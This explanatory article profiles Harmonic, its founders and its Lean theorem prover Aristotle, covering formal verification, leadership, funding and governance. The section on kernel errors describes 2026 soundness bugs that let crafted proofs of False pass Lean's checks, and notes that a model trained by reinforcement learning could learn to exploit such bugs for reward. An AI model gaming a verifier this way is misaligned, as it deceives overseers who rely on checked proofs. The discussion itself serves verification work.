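# Harmonic, its founders Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim, and its theorem prover Aristotle

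## Formal proofs in Lean and what a checked proof establishes

Harmonic, an AI company that Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim founded in 2023, builds Aristotle, a system that searches for mathematical proofs. Aristotle writes those proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step. Harmonic argues that people can trust its AI because of this check.

### Informal and formal proofs

Most mathematicians write informal proofs, in prose mixed with symbols, for readers who know the field. They skip steps that such readers can fill in and cite known results. The argument counts as a proof once competent readers have checked it and found no gaps. This mostly works, but it is slow, and tired referees miss mistakes. A formal proof states the same argument in a language with fixed rules, so that a computer can check whether each step follows.

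Writing a formal proof takes a lot of labour because the writer can't skip a step with the word "clearly". *Aristotle* (2025), the Harmonic Team's technical report on the company's system, calls formalizing by hand arduous. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), a participant in a workshop on the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers, recalls working eight hours a day for five days to prove the remaining goals.

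Lean began at Microsoft in the early 2010s as a tool for verifying that software works as intended, according to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, and mathematicians took it up later. It is both a programming language and a proof assistant. In ordinary programming, a type is a label such as "whole number" or "list of names", and the compiler rejects a program that puts a name where a number belongs. In Lean, a mathematical statement is also a type, and the values of that type are its proofs. Checking a proof therefore means checking that a piece of code has the stated type.

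Lean users can build on Mathlib, the community's shared library of mathematics, which has over a million lines according to the Lean project. A user who needs a fact about prime numbers can usually look it up there. The workshop's lemmas (the smaller results on the way to a theorem) went into the library too, so later users can rely on them. Mathlib also supplies definitions, so the meaning of a Lean statement about primes depends on how the library defines "prime".

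### One proof, line by line

As a user writes a proof, Lean displays a proof state, which contains what the user may assume so far and the goal, meaning what remains to be proved. A tactic is a command that changes the state by carrying out one step of the proof. The theorem below states that "p and (q or r)" implies "(p and q) or (p and r)". For example, if a shop is open and has bread or milk, then it is open and has bread, or it is open and has milk. The symbol ∧ stands for "and", ∨ for "or", and → for "implies".

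```lean
theorem and_or_split (p q r : Prop) :
    p ∧ (q ∨ r) → (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ r) := by
  intro h
  have hp := h.left
  have hqr := h.right
  cases hqr with
  | inl hq =>
    apply Or.inl
    exact ⟨hp, hq⟩
  | inr hr =>
    apply Or.inr
    exact ⟨hp, hr⟩
```

The first two lines name the theorem, declare that p, q and r are propositions, and give the formal statement. The word `by` opens the list of tactics. The table shows the proof state after each tactic. The assumption h stays available throughout, but the table omits it once both of its halves have names.

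| Tactic | Assumptions | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | none | p ∧ (q ∨ r) → (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ r) |
| `intro h` | h : p ∧ (q ∨ r) | (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ r) |
| `have hp := h.left` | h : p ∧ (q ∨ r); hp : p | (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ r) |
| `have hqr := h.right` | hp : p; hqr : q ∨ r | (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ r) |
| `cases hqr`, first goal | hp : p; hq : q | (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ r) |
| `cases hqr`, second goal | hp : p; hr : r | (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ r) |
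| `apply Or.inl` in the first goal | hp : p; hq : q | p ∧ q |
| `exact ⟨hp, hq⟩` | | first goal closed |
| `apply Or.inr` in the second goal | hp : p; hr : r | p ∧ r |
| `exact ⟨hp, hr⟩` | | no goals left |

To prove an "if … then" statement one assumes the first part, and `intro h` does that, giving the assumption the name h. The two `have` lines take h apart. Then comes the only interesting moment. Knowing "q or r" does not tell anyone which of the two holds, so `cases` replaces the single goal with two, one where q holds and one where r does, and the proof has to close both. In the first, `apply Or.inl` commits to the left side of the "or", which shrinks the goal to p ∧ q, and `exact` hands over the finished article, a proof of p paired with a proof of q. Had the user offered `hp` alone, Lean would have reported an error, because a proof of p does not have the type p ∧ q. (The Harmonic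 Team uses the same law to illustrate Aristotle's search, where a split like this one means that the system must succeed on every branch.)

A user who gets stuck on the second case can write `sorry` there, which is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The file still compiles, with a warning, and the user can keep working elsewhere. Aristotle's search takes Lean code containing `sorry` and tries to replace each one with a proof. The Harmonic Team counts a problem as solved only when no `sorry` remains.

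### The kernel and the trusted base

Tactics can be long, clever programs, and some of them have bugs. This matters less than one might expect. Every tactic has to produce a proof term, a piece of code in Lean's core language, and a separate component called the kernel does nothing except check such terms. As Lean's developers explain in their reference manual, a bug in a tactic therefore does not threaten the soundness of the system. For the theorem above, the term amounts to this:

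```lean
fun h => Or.elim h.right
  (fun hq => Or.inl ⟨h.left, hq⟩)
  (fun hr => Or.inr ⟨h.left, hr⟩)
```

The term is a function that takes any proof of p ∧ (q ∨ r) and returns a proof of (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ r). The kernel checks it the same way whether a person, a tactic or an erratic language model wrote it.

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly before "Lean accepted this" implies "this proof is valid". It includes the kernel, the soundness of the logic that the kernel implements, and the axioms, which are statements that a proof assumes without proof. A user can list a theorem's axioms by typing `#print axioms` and the theorem's name. The and/or theorem depends on none. Much of Mathlib depends on three that Lean's developers describe as standard and benign: `propext` (two propositions that imply each other are equal), `Quot.sound` (which lets mathematicians treat related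 objects as equal) and `Classical.choice` (which lets them pick an element from any nonempty collection). If `sorryAx` appears in the list, the theorem or something it relies on is unfinished, even if the editor shows a tick beside the theorem. Any other name means that somebody added an assumption, and trusting the theorem then requires trusting that assumption.

The reference kernel is a C++ program, so its checks are reliable only if it was compiled correctly. Some proofs also save time by running a heavy calculation as compiled Lean code, whose result the kernel accepts without checking. These proofs therefore depend on Lean's own compiler as well. The dependency on Lean's compiler appears in the list of axioms, as `Lean.trustCompiler` up to version 4.28 and as a separate axiom for each calculation since then.

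A checked proof also depends on the arithmetic library, the memory management and the hardware. Lean 4.34.0 (2026) began to require a recent version of GMP, a widely used library for large numbers, because bugs in older versions could make Lean unsound in corner cases. A faulty chip could in principle have the same effect, and the practical defence is to repeat the check on other machines.

### Errors in the kernel

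People have found errors in the kernel, several of them in the summer of 2026 and mostly with the help of AI. They usually demonstrate an error by getting the kernel to accept a proof of `False`, the proposition that should have no proof. Every statement follows from `False`, so a kernel that accepts such a proof would accept a proof of any statement.

On 22 July the developers released Lean 4.32.1 (2026) to fix a bug that Patrick Hulin had discovered with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a hostile program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a program already had cruder ways to cheat. A worse bug surfaced within days. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for generating sequences of numbers, and the file contained no `sorry`. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short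 proof of `False`. The kernel had failed to check certain arguments in the definitions of nested data types. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report, according to their postmortem, which is quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

This second bug got past even comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for proofs from untrusted sources. A person using comparator writes the theorem statement in their own file. The tool builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, exports it as inert data, replays that data through the kernel or an outside checker, and confirms that the theorem matches the person's file. One outside checker, nanoda, did not have this bug. But according to the notes to Lean 4.32.2 (2026), Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and an unrelated one in nanoda.

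The notes to Lean 4.33.0, dated 10 August 2026, list twelve fixes and hardening measures, five of them labeled as soundness problems. Two of those five, including the Collatz bug, affected users of comparator. Version 4.34.0, released in September, fixed three more bugs that allowed a proof of `False`. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three using the company's internal models. Two were in the kernel. The third was in the runtime beneath it, in a 32-bit counter used to manage memory. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes free, an attacker could make the counter overflow and use the resulting damage to prove `False`.

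These bugs should worry a mathematician formalizing her own work very little, since the September bugs required deliberately constructed input and the July bugs required a malicious program. They are more worrying for AI-written proofs. Lean's developers distinguish honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to deceive, and they put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. By that standard, a proof from Aristotle that nobody has read should get the strictest check available, regardless of Harmonic's intentions.

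The main remedy for kernel bugs is checking proofs with more than one kernel. In a June talk, Lean's developers (2026) listed versions in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and argued that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. A bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another, according to the Hindustan Times article. That is usually true, but nanoda also accepted the bogus proof from one of the September bugs.

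The most thorough check so far was of a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found with its model Claude and released in November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that within a day dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same exported proof. Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers accepted the export. Two of the independent ones, `con-leche` and `con-ron`, have themselves been verified: if set theory is sound, neither will ever let a false proof through. A shared error is still conceivable, but it would have to occur in programs that different people wrote in different languages.

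### Hallucination, reward and translation

A language model learns from a huge amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next. A false sentence in the right style can be as likely as a true one, especially on subjects the text rarely covers, and the model on its own doesn't check the sentence against the facts. Later training can make this worse if graders give credit for a lucky guess but none for "I don't know". A false statement that the model presents as true is called a hallucination. In a proof, it tends to be a lemma that doesn't exist or a conclusion that doesn't follow from the earlier steps. One such step can invalidate pages of otherwise correct work, but Lean reports an error when it checks that step.

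That error message is also useful for training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a scorer gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The quality of the scorer limits how well this works. For informal proofs, the scorer has to be an expert, who is slow and expensive, or another language model, which may overlook a gap. Lean checks proofs automatically, as often as training requires, and the Harmonic Team describes it as "a reliable and fast reward signal".

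Lean's checker is not a perfectly reliable source of reward for training. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns the reward, so a model that stumbled on a kernel bug would get full reward for an invalid proof and learn to produce more like it. Bugs like those that surfaced in 2026 could therefore affect training as well as the final check. A valid proof can also be useless for training, and the Harmonic Team filters out trivial ones before training on the rest.

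Lean can only check proofs of formal statements, and most mathematics is written in prose. Harmonic had collected too many problems for people to translate by hand, so it turned to autoformalization, in which an AI translates ordinary-language mathematics into Lean. Its system drafts a formal statement, evaluates the draft using Lean's responses, and corrects it. An AI can translate proofs in the same way, and Lean's kernel will reject a translated proof that is wrong. But Lean cannot detect that a statement has been mistranslated if the result is still valid Lean.

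Suppose a translator formalizing the and/or theorem mistakenly adds the assumption that p is false. The theorem now has a one-line proof, because p would have to be both true and false, and the same line would prove any other conclusion. The kernel accepts the proof, and the list of axioms shows no problem. Harmonic's training pipeline guards against such mismatches. When the data include an informal proof, a judge predicts whether the formal proof is faithful to it, and the system discards those that seem unfaithful. The judge's prediction is far less certain than the kernel's check.

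Lean's developers treat whether a theorem has a valid proof and what its statement means as separate questions. The kernel certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody has to read the statement and the definitions it uses to find out whether the statement is the one people meant. The developers list human error in the statement as a remaining risk even after the strictest check. For the Riemann Hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities used a statement that was already in Mathlib and that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. They put it in a separate file that imports only Mathlib and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

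## The two founders and how they divide the leadership

Tudor Achim is Harmonic's chief executive and Vlad Tenev is its executive chairman. Tenev is also chairman, chief executive and president of Robinhood, the American brokerage and trading app, which is a public company. The founders chose Lean at the very start, before they had a system that could prove anything.

A chief executive runs a company from day to day. A chairman leads the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and can dismiss him. An executive chairman also takes part in management, but some are in the office every morning while others appear for big decisions and fundraising. You can't tell from the title alone how much of Harmonic Tenev runs.

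### Tenev before Harmonic

Tenev was born in Varna, Bulgaria, in 1987 and spent his early childhood in a collapsing economy. On John Collison's podcast Cheeky Pint, he recalled that inflation was about 150% when he was four. His father left for a master's degree at the University of Delaware, his mother followed, and Tenev stayed with his grandparents until his parents could afford to send for him. When he was born, his grandparents had opened a savings account for him with the equivalent of $2,000, which was worth $10 by 1997. His grandfather kept his own wealth in copper cookware.

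Tenev came to mathematics through physics. In Cognitive Revolution's *Mathematical Superintelligence*, a podcast interview with both founders from early 2026, he says he arrived at Stanford with questions about string theory and the Big Bang, and that the physicists kept sending him to the mathematics department. He wrote his honours thesis there under Larry Guth, who suggested he go on to the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Terence Tao, one of the most celebrated living mathematicians, taught Tenev's first-year graduate analysis course there and lent him a book that he still has.

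Tenev left his PhD program at UCLA after a year. "I am a dropout," he says in Sequoia Capital's 2024 podcast interview *Why Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic Think AI Is About to Change Math*. He has a master's degree from UCLA but no doctorate, although he sometimes speaks of "my PhD", and he studied with Tao only through a course and some supervised reading. According to *Trade Winds*, Index Ventures' profile of him, he had come to see academic mathematics as a job like any other, with many duties besides research. Then Baiju Bhatt, a friend from Stanford who had gone to work at a high-frequency trading firm, phoned to suggest that they start their own.

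Their trading firm failed fairly quickly, but they learned from it that three engineers with good software could manage billions of dollars in trades a day, while ordinary brokers charged customers $7.95 to $9.95 per trade. In 2013 they founded Robinhood, which charged no commission.

According to Robinhood's April 2026 proxy statement, Tenev and Bhatt were the company's joint chief executives until November 2020, when Tenev took over alone. He became chairman in March 2021.

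### Achim before Harmonic

Achim has said much less about himself publicly. He studied at Carnegie Mellon University, worked at the question-and-answer site Quora and began a doctorate at Stanford that he did not finish. He also co-founded the self-driving company Helm.ai, where he was chief technology officer, according to the notes to Summation with Auren Hoffman's *Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim on mathematical superintelligence* (2026). In *Solving the AI Reasoning Gap* (2024), Jan Hammer of Index Ventures credits the founding team with long experience of training large models at Helm and Quora. Index has invested in Harmonic, so Hammer has an interest in praising the team, but that experience is relevant.

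Achim told Sequoia Capital that he and a close friend were already discussing reinforcement learning for theorem proving in 2015 and 2016, before Harmonic existed. The obstacle was the number of possible moves. A Go player chooses from a few hundred points on the board, but the next step of a proof can be anything a mathematician could write down, and the AI systems of the time had no good way to choose from unlimited options. Language models, which can generate arbitrary text, later provided a way to do this.

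### How Harmonic started

According to Hammer, Tudor Achim, a self-driving entrepreneur, and Vlad Tenev, a finance founder, had both become fascinated by the idea of using AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven math problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. They joined forces in 2023. Hammer does not describe their first meeting, and neither founder does in the Sequoia or Cognitive Revolution interviews.

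Tenev said on Cheeky Pint that the problem was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. He pictured a phone app that would photograph the hypothesis on a chalkboard and return a formally verified proof.

Achim gave Cognitive Revolution a less cheerful version, which he called the company's founding thought experiment. AI models were bad at elementary-school mathematics in 2022 and bad at high-school mathematics in 2023. If the trend continued for ten years and somebody asked a model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, it would produce perhaps 100,000 pages. The proof would probably contain a mistake, and no reader could understand enough of it to find the mistake or learn anything from the rest.

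From this, the founders hypothesized that formal output would make such a proof trustworthy, and easier to digest because a reader could click through to any definition. They also hypothesized that formal checking would make reinforcement learning for mathematics more efficient.

The first has held up well on trust. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is very close to what Achim and Tenev had imagined, and people could accept it without reading it. This is awkward for Harmonic because the AI was Anthropic's. The proof also does little to support the claim about digestibility, since a proof that long stays unreadable however conveniently its definitions are linked.

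Achim considers the second hypothesis proven too, because Harmonic reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for high-school students, with what he says were far fewer resources than the big laboratories. But he gives no figures for the difference, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the same level that year with informal proofs. A small team may also do well because it has good people or works on nothing else. The result shows that the formal approach can compete, which many people would have doubted in 2023, but I don't think it shows more than that. Achim also accepts that people can still debate the most efficient way to train a model.

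Tenev started learning Lean while he and Achim were planning the business, and he calls the choice between formal and informal mathematics "a pretty early decision". As a graduate student he had barely used a computer except to type up his work. In Lean he found mathematicians sharing code and running projects with dozens of collaborators around the world. Achim told Sequoia the practical reason for the choice was that Lean had become good enough and Mathlib large enough to build on. Lean 4, the version Harmonic adopted, was officially released in September 2023.

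Harmonic started in 2023, according to both Achim and Hammer. Tenev's recollections also place the start in that year, but they don't settle the month. He remembers Lean 4 coming out in about the month the company launched, and he remembers that GPT-4, the OpenAI model that convinced him language models were beginning to reason, had just appeared. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and Lean 4 six months later. Some profiles date the company's start to 2024, probably because the Sequoia interview and Hammer's announcement of a $75 million investment both appeared that year.

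Tenev also told Cognitive Revolution that he and Achim were "just the first to see" that language models and Lean belonged together. This is hard to believe, because DeepMind's formal system, AlphaProof, performed at silver-medal level at the Olympiad in 2024, as he notes in the same interview, and DeepMind's researchers must have begun work on it before that summer.

### Who decides what

The founders never say in these interviews how they divide their duties. They say "we" about almost every decision, so the best evidence is who answers which question.

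Achim is a technical chief executive and answers most of the questions about research. When the host of Cognitive Revolution asked how Harmonic trains Aristotle, Achim explained what the company optimizes for, when it starts from an existing language model, and why it has never paid mathematicians to compare proofs for elegance. He said Harmonic's AI researchers use intuition to balance brute force against more efficient proofs.

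Tenev tends to take the questions about product. He explained why Harmonic had released Aristotle as a command-line tool before giving it a web page, and why the company now steers users away from requests that have little to do with mathematics. He knew that the web version was a week old and that an earlier version of Aristotle would have tried to formalize "all is love", which suggests that his work as chairman goes beyond attending board meetings.

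Their roles overlap, though. Achim explained the major product decision to open Aristotle to the public so that mathematicians could choose the problems, instead of hiring a few of them to work in secret. Tenev volunteered technical details about geometry and autoformalization.

There is even less evidence about who leads hiring and fundraising. Neither founder tells Cognitive Revolution who makes the final decisions on either, and Hammer says only that "they" assembled the team. A chief executive usually hires the staff, and a well-connected chairman usually helps raise money. Harmonic may well work this way, but that is a guess based on the founders' titles.

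Both men speak for the company in public. They appeared together in all three interviews devoted to Harmonic (Sequoia's, Cognitive Revolution's and Auren Hoffman's). Tenev also brings up Harmonic when he is a guest as Robinhood's chief executive. Tenev is quicker to name a date. When the Sequoia hosts asked in which year Harmonic would win the Olympiad, Achim twice said "Soon" and Tenev said "Maybe 2024".

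Harmonic achieved its gold-medal-level result in July 2025. Some profiles wrongly date it to July 2024, which may be due to Tenev's guess or to confusion with AlphaProof's silver-level result from that month.

Achim is usually the more cautious founder, but he told Cognitive Revolution that by 2030 people would have theoretical explanations for essentially everything. The founders' one open disagreement is about how far mathematical training carries over to other work. Tenev thinks a model that is very good at mathematics should eventually write good history essays, just as he believes his own mathematical training helped him write them. Achim expressed doubt about this in both interviews. They have teased each other about it since at least 2024, and the disagreement doesn't seem to have affected what the company builds.

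### Tenev's two jobs

Robinhood openly discloses Tenev's second post, describing him on its *Board of Directors* page as "separately" the executive chairman of Harmonic. Stanford Law School's speaker biography, *Vlad Tenev*, has the same wording. Robinhood's proxy statement mentions the post in his biography as a director but does not give the hours it takes.

Robinhood has to list in the statement any dealings with its directors and executives that exceed $120,000 and in which the person has a material interest. The list covers the period since January 2025 and includes no transaction with Harmonic. Shareholders who feared that Tenev might steer Robinhood's money to his other company can take some comfort from this, though it doesn't show how he divides his time between the two.

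Tenev hasn't given a figure for the time he spends on Harmonic either, at least in the Sequoia, Cognitive Revolution and Cheeky Pint interviews. On Cheeky Pint, Harmonic came up in the last question, after an hour about Robinhood. "It's going very well, actually," Tenev replied. "Those guys have been—" Collison then cut in with a joke. I would give "those guys" little weight as a sign that Tenev is rarely there, because he switched to "we" in his next answer and spoke about Lean and verification in some detail.

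Tenev's comments about Robinhood on the same podcast are better evidence that he has little time to spare. Robinhood's senior leaders and executives work in the office five days a week, and Tenev said that a leader must be willing to do "to an even higher degree, what you ask of everyone else". If he follows his own rule, he can work on Harmonic only in the evenings, on weekends and between meetings. Robinhood had also gone from one product launch event a year to at least four. His letter to shareholders covers prediction markets, banking, credit cards, a cryptocurrency exchange bought in 2025 and an expansion into Asia, and each of these seems to need active management.

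An emergency at Robinhood would leave Tenev no attention to spare for his work as Harmonic's chairman, and Harmonic has no control over when one happens. In January 2021, when small investors drove up the price of GameStop shares, Robinhood suddenly needed cash to cover its customers' trades. In Sequoia Capital's *The Wartime CEO*, the host Brian Halligan describes the 5 a.m. phone call telling Tenev to raise $3 billion by the end of the day.

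Faced with a similar choice, Bhatt gave up his executive post at Robinhood in March 2024 but kept his board seat. He had become chief executive of Aetherflux, a renewable-energy company he founded, the previous October. Tenev kept his Robinhood job and let Achim run Harmonic. This is Harmonic's most important safeguard against a distracted chairman, because the research can continue without him. The arrangement would come under strain if the founders disagreed about something large, such as a sale of the company, and Tenev had no time to work through it.

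Harmonic probably benefits from the arrangement anyway. A company that trains AI models needs a lot of capital, and investors who already know Tenev are easier to approach. When Sonya Huang of Sequoia introduced the founders in 2024, she mentioned that her firm had known him for many years. Hammer cites the experience of building Robinhood as one reason he thinks the team is well suited to its task. Tenev also has contacts in mathematics. He still sees Tao when he is in Los Angeles, and he sounded out a young MIT professor when he and Achim were starting.

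Tenev also brings an audience of people who tune in to hear about stock trading, few of whom would otherwise learn about formal proofs. But this kind of publicity can misrepresent what Harmonic does. An online listing for his appearance on Tetragrammaton with Rick Rubin (2026) wrongly describes the company as a platform for "organizing and analyzing business and market data", an understandable mistake given that its chairman runs a brokerage.

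I think Harmonic probably gains more than it loses from having Tenev as a part-time chairman. Achim runs the company full time, and Tenev brings money and connections that help a young laboratory. In 2025 Harmonic had its Olympiad result, and Robinhood had what Tenev called "a landmark year", with retirement assets doubling to $26.5 billion. These results are consistent with my view, though nobody can say how either company would have done with Tenev's undivided attention.

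Robinhood's other shareholders benefit less obviously from the arrangement. They get whatever Tenev learns about AI, but they bear the risk that Harmonic distracts him, and most of them own no part of it. Tenev told Fortune (2024) that he holds quarterly meetings at which he imagines that a veteran such as Frank Slootman, the former head of the software company Snowflake, has replaced him. On Cheeky Pint he said that Slootman would ask why the company was investing so much in things that made no money. A new chief executive with that attitude would probably not choose to work on a theorem prover as well.

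Robinhood's board reviews Tenev's performance every year. The lead independent director collects confidential feedback from the other directors and senior executives on topics including strategy, execution and team-building. Robinhood does not list outside work among these topics, though if Tenev neglected the company, his review on execution would presumably suffer.

Outside shareholders who objected to Tenev's second job could do little about it, because he and Bhatt held a majority of the voting shares when Fortune profiled him in 2024. Under an agreement that took effect around Robinhood's stock-market listing, each must vote all his shares for the other's election to the board and against any attempt to remove him.

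## The team, the investors and control of the company

At the start of 2026, Harmonic had fewer than 30 employees, had raised $295 million from investors and was giving its product away. The founders held two of the three board seats it had announced, and a partner at Sequoia Capital held the third.

### The staff

The *Aristotle* paper lists 23 contributors, including both founders. The list is alphabetical, so it doesn't show who led the work. Some of them have a background in Lean that few people have. Alex Best and Yury Kudryashov came from the Lean community and had contributed to Mathlib before they worked on Aristotle. Aidan Swope co-wrote LeanDojo, a 2023 paper on using language models to prove theorems in Lean.

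Four contributors hold university posts. Sergei Gukov is at the California Institute of Technology, Daniel Halpern-Leistner at Cornell and Harold Williams at the University of Southern California. Alexander Meiburg is at the University of Waterloo and the Perimeter Institute, a Canadian centre for theoretical physics. Meiburg's part is the easiest to trace, because he submitted several of Aristotle's proofs to Mathlib under his own name. A person has to propose a proof to the library and answer the reviewers' questions, even if an AI wrote it.

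The paper doesn't specify whether the four academics work for Harmonic part-time, on leave or as advisers. It is therefore unclear how many of the 23 are among the staff of under 30 that Axios reported in *Nvidia investing in math AI startup Harmonic* in January 2026.

Harmonic's hiring has moved towards engineering. When it announced its first large funding round in 2024, it was recruiting in research, engineering and mathematics. In October 2026 its careers page, *The future of software is verified*, listed nine openings, three of them open to people in London. All nine were under engineering and none was specifically for a mathematician, which fits the company's turn towards checking software and chips.

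Harmonic has announced little about senior staff in 2026. The timeline in its *Building the world's most advanced reasoning engine* has only two entries for the year, research sponsorships for mathematicians in January and a product launch in October. Companies seldom advertise departures, so the lack of any in the timeline is weak evidence that everyone stayed.

Achim and Tenev both speak for Harmonic in the press, including about its finances. Tenev gave Bloomberg the company's valuation in July 2025, and Achim told Reuters that November how Harmonic would spend the money from its latest funding round. Bloomberg Law's *Robinhood CEO's AI Math Startup Valued at Nearly $900 Million* (2025) describes Tenev's chairmanship as "a non-operating role". This is the clearest public description of his post, but it understates his involvement in the product.

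### The funding rounds

| Date | Round | Amount | Lead investor | Valuation | Stake bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Series A | $75 million | Sequoia Capital | $325 million | 23% |
| July 2025 | Series B | $100 million | Kleiner Perkins | $875 million | 11% |
| November 2025 | Series C | $120 million | Ribbit Capital | $1.45 billion | 8% |
| January 2026 | Nvidia joins Series C | not announced | none | $1.45 billion | not announced |

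The valuations are post-money, meaning they include the cash raised in that round. Dividing the amount raised by the valuation therefore gives the share of the company that each round's investors bought. In the Series A, for example, investors paid $75 million at a valuation of $325 million, so they bought about 23%.

If Harmonic issued new shares only for these three rounds, then by the same arithmetic its owners before September 2024 would have kept roughly 77% of the company after the first round, 68% after the second and 62% after the third. The real figure is probably lower, because start-ups usually issue shares to their staff as well. How the founders split their part is not public.

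Harmonic's valuation more than quadrupled in 14 months, while it had no revenue. Achim credited the Olympiad result with attracting investors, according to Reuters' *Robinhood CEO's math-focused AI startup Harmonic valued at $1.45 billion* (2025). The result can explain only part of the rise, because investors had agreed to a valuation of $875 million before the public knew of the medal-level score. Harmonic announced that funding round, its Series B, on 10 July 2025 and the Olympiad result on 28 July. Four months later, investors valued the company about 50% higher, at $1.33 billion before their new investment of $120 million.

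Nvidia invested in Harmonic's Series C. Harmonic told Axios in January that Nvidia was joining the $120 million round at the existing valuation, but Axios gave no figure for Nvidia's contribution. It is also unclear whether Nvidia's money was included in the $120 million or added to it. A Reuters report that CNA carried on 27 October 2026 named Nvidia's venture capital arm as a backer and still put the round at $120 million.

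That report also treated the November 2025 round as Harmonic's latest, and the company's own timeline lists no later funding.

### Investors who also backed Robinhood

All three lead investors, Sequoia, Kleiner Perkins and Ribbit, had invested in Robinhood while it was private. So had Index Ventures and DST Global, which took part in Harmonic's Series A. Harmonic also listed several smaller backers in that round, including Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, and the actor Jared Leto.

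Investors often back a founder again if they did well the first time, and there is nothing improper in that, but it makes the funding weaker evidence for Harmonic's technology. A firm that had watched Tenev build Robinhood might invest mostly because of him, while an investor who had never heard of him would have to be persuaded that formal proofs are a good business. An outsider can't tell how much of the $1.45 billion valuation reflects Aristotle rather than Tenev. Many investors also took part in more than one round, and the later ones could rely on the earlier ones' decisions, so the three rounds are not independent judgments.

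Ilya Fushman, the partner who handles Kleiner Perkins' stake in Harmonic, was previously a general partner at Index, another Harmonic investor, according to Kleiner Perkins' page *Ilya Fushman*. Charlie Cheever, who joined the Series B, co-founded Quora, where Achim once worked.

The overlap doesn't mean that Robinhood controls Harmonic or has paid for it. Robinhood's proxy statement lists no transaction between the two companies, and a venture firm that owns part of both has no obvious way to make one serve the other. A conflict of interest could arise more easily if Robinhood became a customer, because Tenev would have an interest on each side of the contract. In its Series B announcement, Harmonic named financial services and blockchain among the industries that might want verified software, and Robinhood works in both.

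Nvidia has a different commercial interest. It designs chips, and Harmonic wants to verify chip designs, so Nvidia could become a customer. It could also be a supplier, since most AI companies train their models on its hardware. If Harmonic does too, some of Nvidia's investment will return to Nvidia as revenue. Its decision to invest still has some weight as a technical opinion, because a chipmaker knows what a design error costs, but the stake may be very small by Nvidia's standards.

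### Growth and revenue

Harmonic told Axios that it would use some of the Series C money to grow from under 30 people to between 50 and 75. The company has clearly hired since. Its careers page quotes a Holly M. and a Vicki C., who match none of the paper's contributors and so probably joined later or work outside research. The page lists nine openings but gives no headcount, so it's unclear how close Harmonic is to its target.

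Harmonic planned to spend most of the money on computing. It trains and runs a language model, which had more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) at the time of the Olympiad. It also runs Lean on many ordinary processors, rented from Google's cloud service, to test the steps the model proposes. A hard problem can take many attempts, so Harmonic's computing costs rise with the difficulty of the mathematics as well as the number of users.

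In its first three years Harmonic had little or no revenue to cover these costs. In July 2025 the company wrote of "rapid progress towards commercializing" Aristotle, but in November Reuters still described it as "pre-revenue". Developers could connect their own software to Aristotle for free, and Achim said Harmonic would explore commercialization in the future. He expected demand from carmakers, aerospace companies and developers of software that must not fail. In January 2026 the service was still a free trial version, and Harmonic wasn't ready to announce how or when it would charge.

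By October 2026, Harmonic had settled on charging customers for what they use, with no licences or per-user fees, according to its product page for *Aristotle*. Large companies can negotiate their own price and run the system on their own machines, which matters to chip designers who won't send unreleased designs to outside servers. Charging by use suits Harmonic's costs because the customers who need the most computing also pay the most.

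The page doesn't give a rate, and Harmonic has not announced any revenue. The page quotes praise for Aristotle from engineers at the chip company Tensordyne and at DIII-D, an American fusion laboratory, but they may not be paying customers. A single large contract would be better evidence of demand than another funding round. Until sales cover the computing bill, Harmonic will depend on its investors, who can ask for more control each time it asks them for money.

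### Control of the company

Harmonic is a private company, so it doesn't have to publish a proxy statement like the one that shows who controls Robinhood. Its legal name is Concordance Inc., and it does business as Harmonic, according to its *Aristotle Terms of Use* (2025). The "Inc." means that it is a corporation. Public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, can also use "Inc.", so the name doesn't show whether Harmonic is one.

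The board is the best-documented part of Harmonic's governance. After the Series A, Andrew Reed of Sequoia joined Achim and Tenev as a director, and Jan Hammer of Index became an observer. Fushman became a second observer after the Series B, as Harmonic announced in July 2025. Observers can speak at board meetings but can't vote. Harmonic's *Announcing Our Series C Funding As We Build Momentum Towards Mathematical Superintelligence* mentions no new seat for Ribbit, which led the round.

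If the board still has three directors with one vote each, the founders can outvote Reed when they agree, and he has the deciding vote when they disagree. This would matter most in a dispute over something like a sale of the company, because a venture investor's fund eventually has to turn its shares into cash, while a founder may prefer to keep working on hard mathematical problems for another ten years.

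Control of the company depends on the rights attached to its shares as well as on board votes. Venture investors usually receive preferred shares, which often let them block a sale or the issue of new shares even when the directors approve. Founders sometimes keep shares with extra votes, as Tenev and Bhatt did at Robinhood. Harmonic's announcements don't describe either arrangement, so the 62% calculated above is only an estimate of ownership, and the founders' voting power could be considerably higher or lower. Nvidia's rights, if it has any beyond those of an ordinary shareholder, are not public either.

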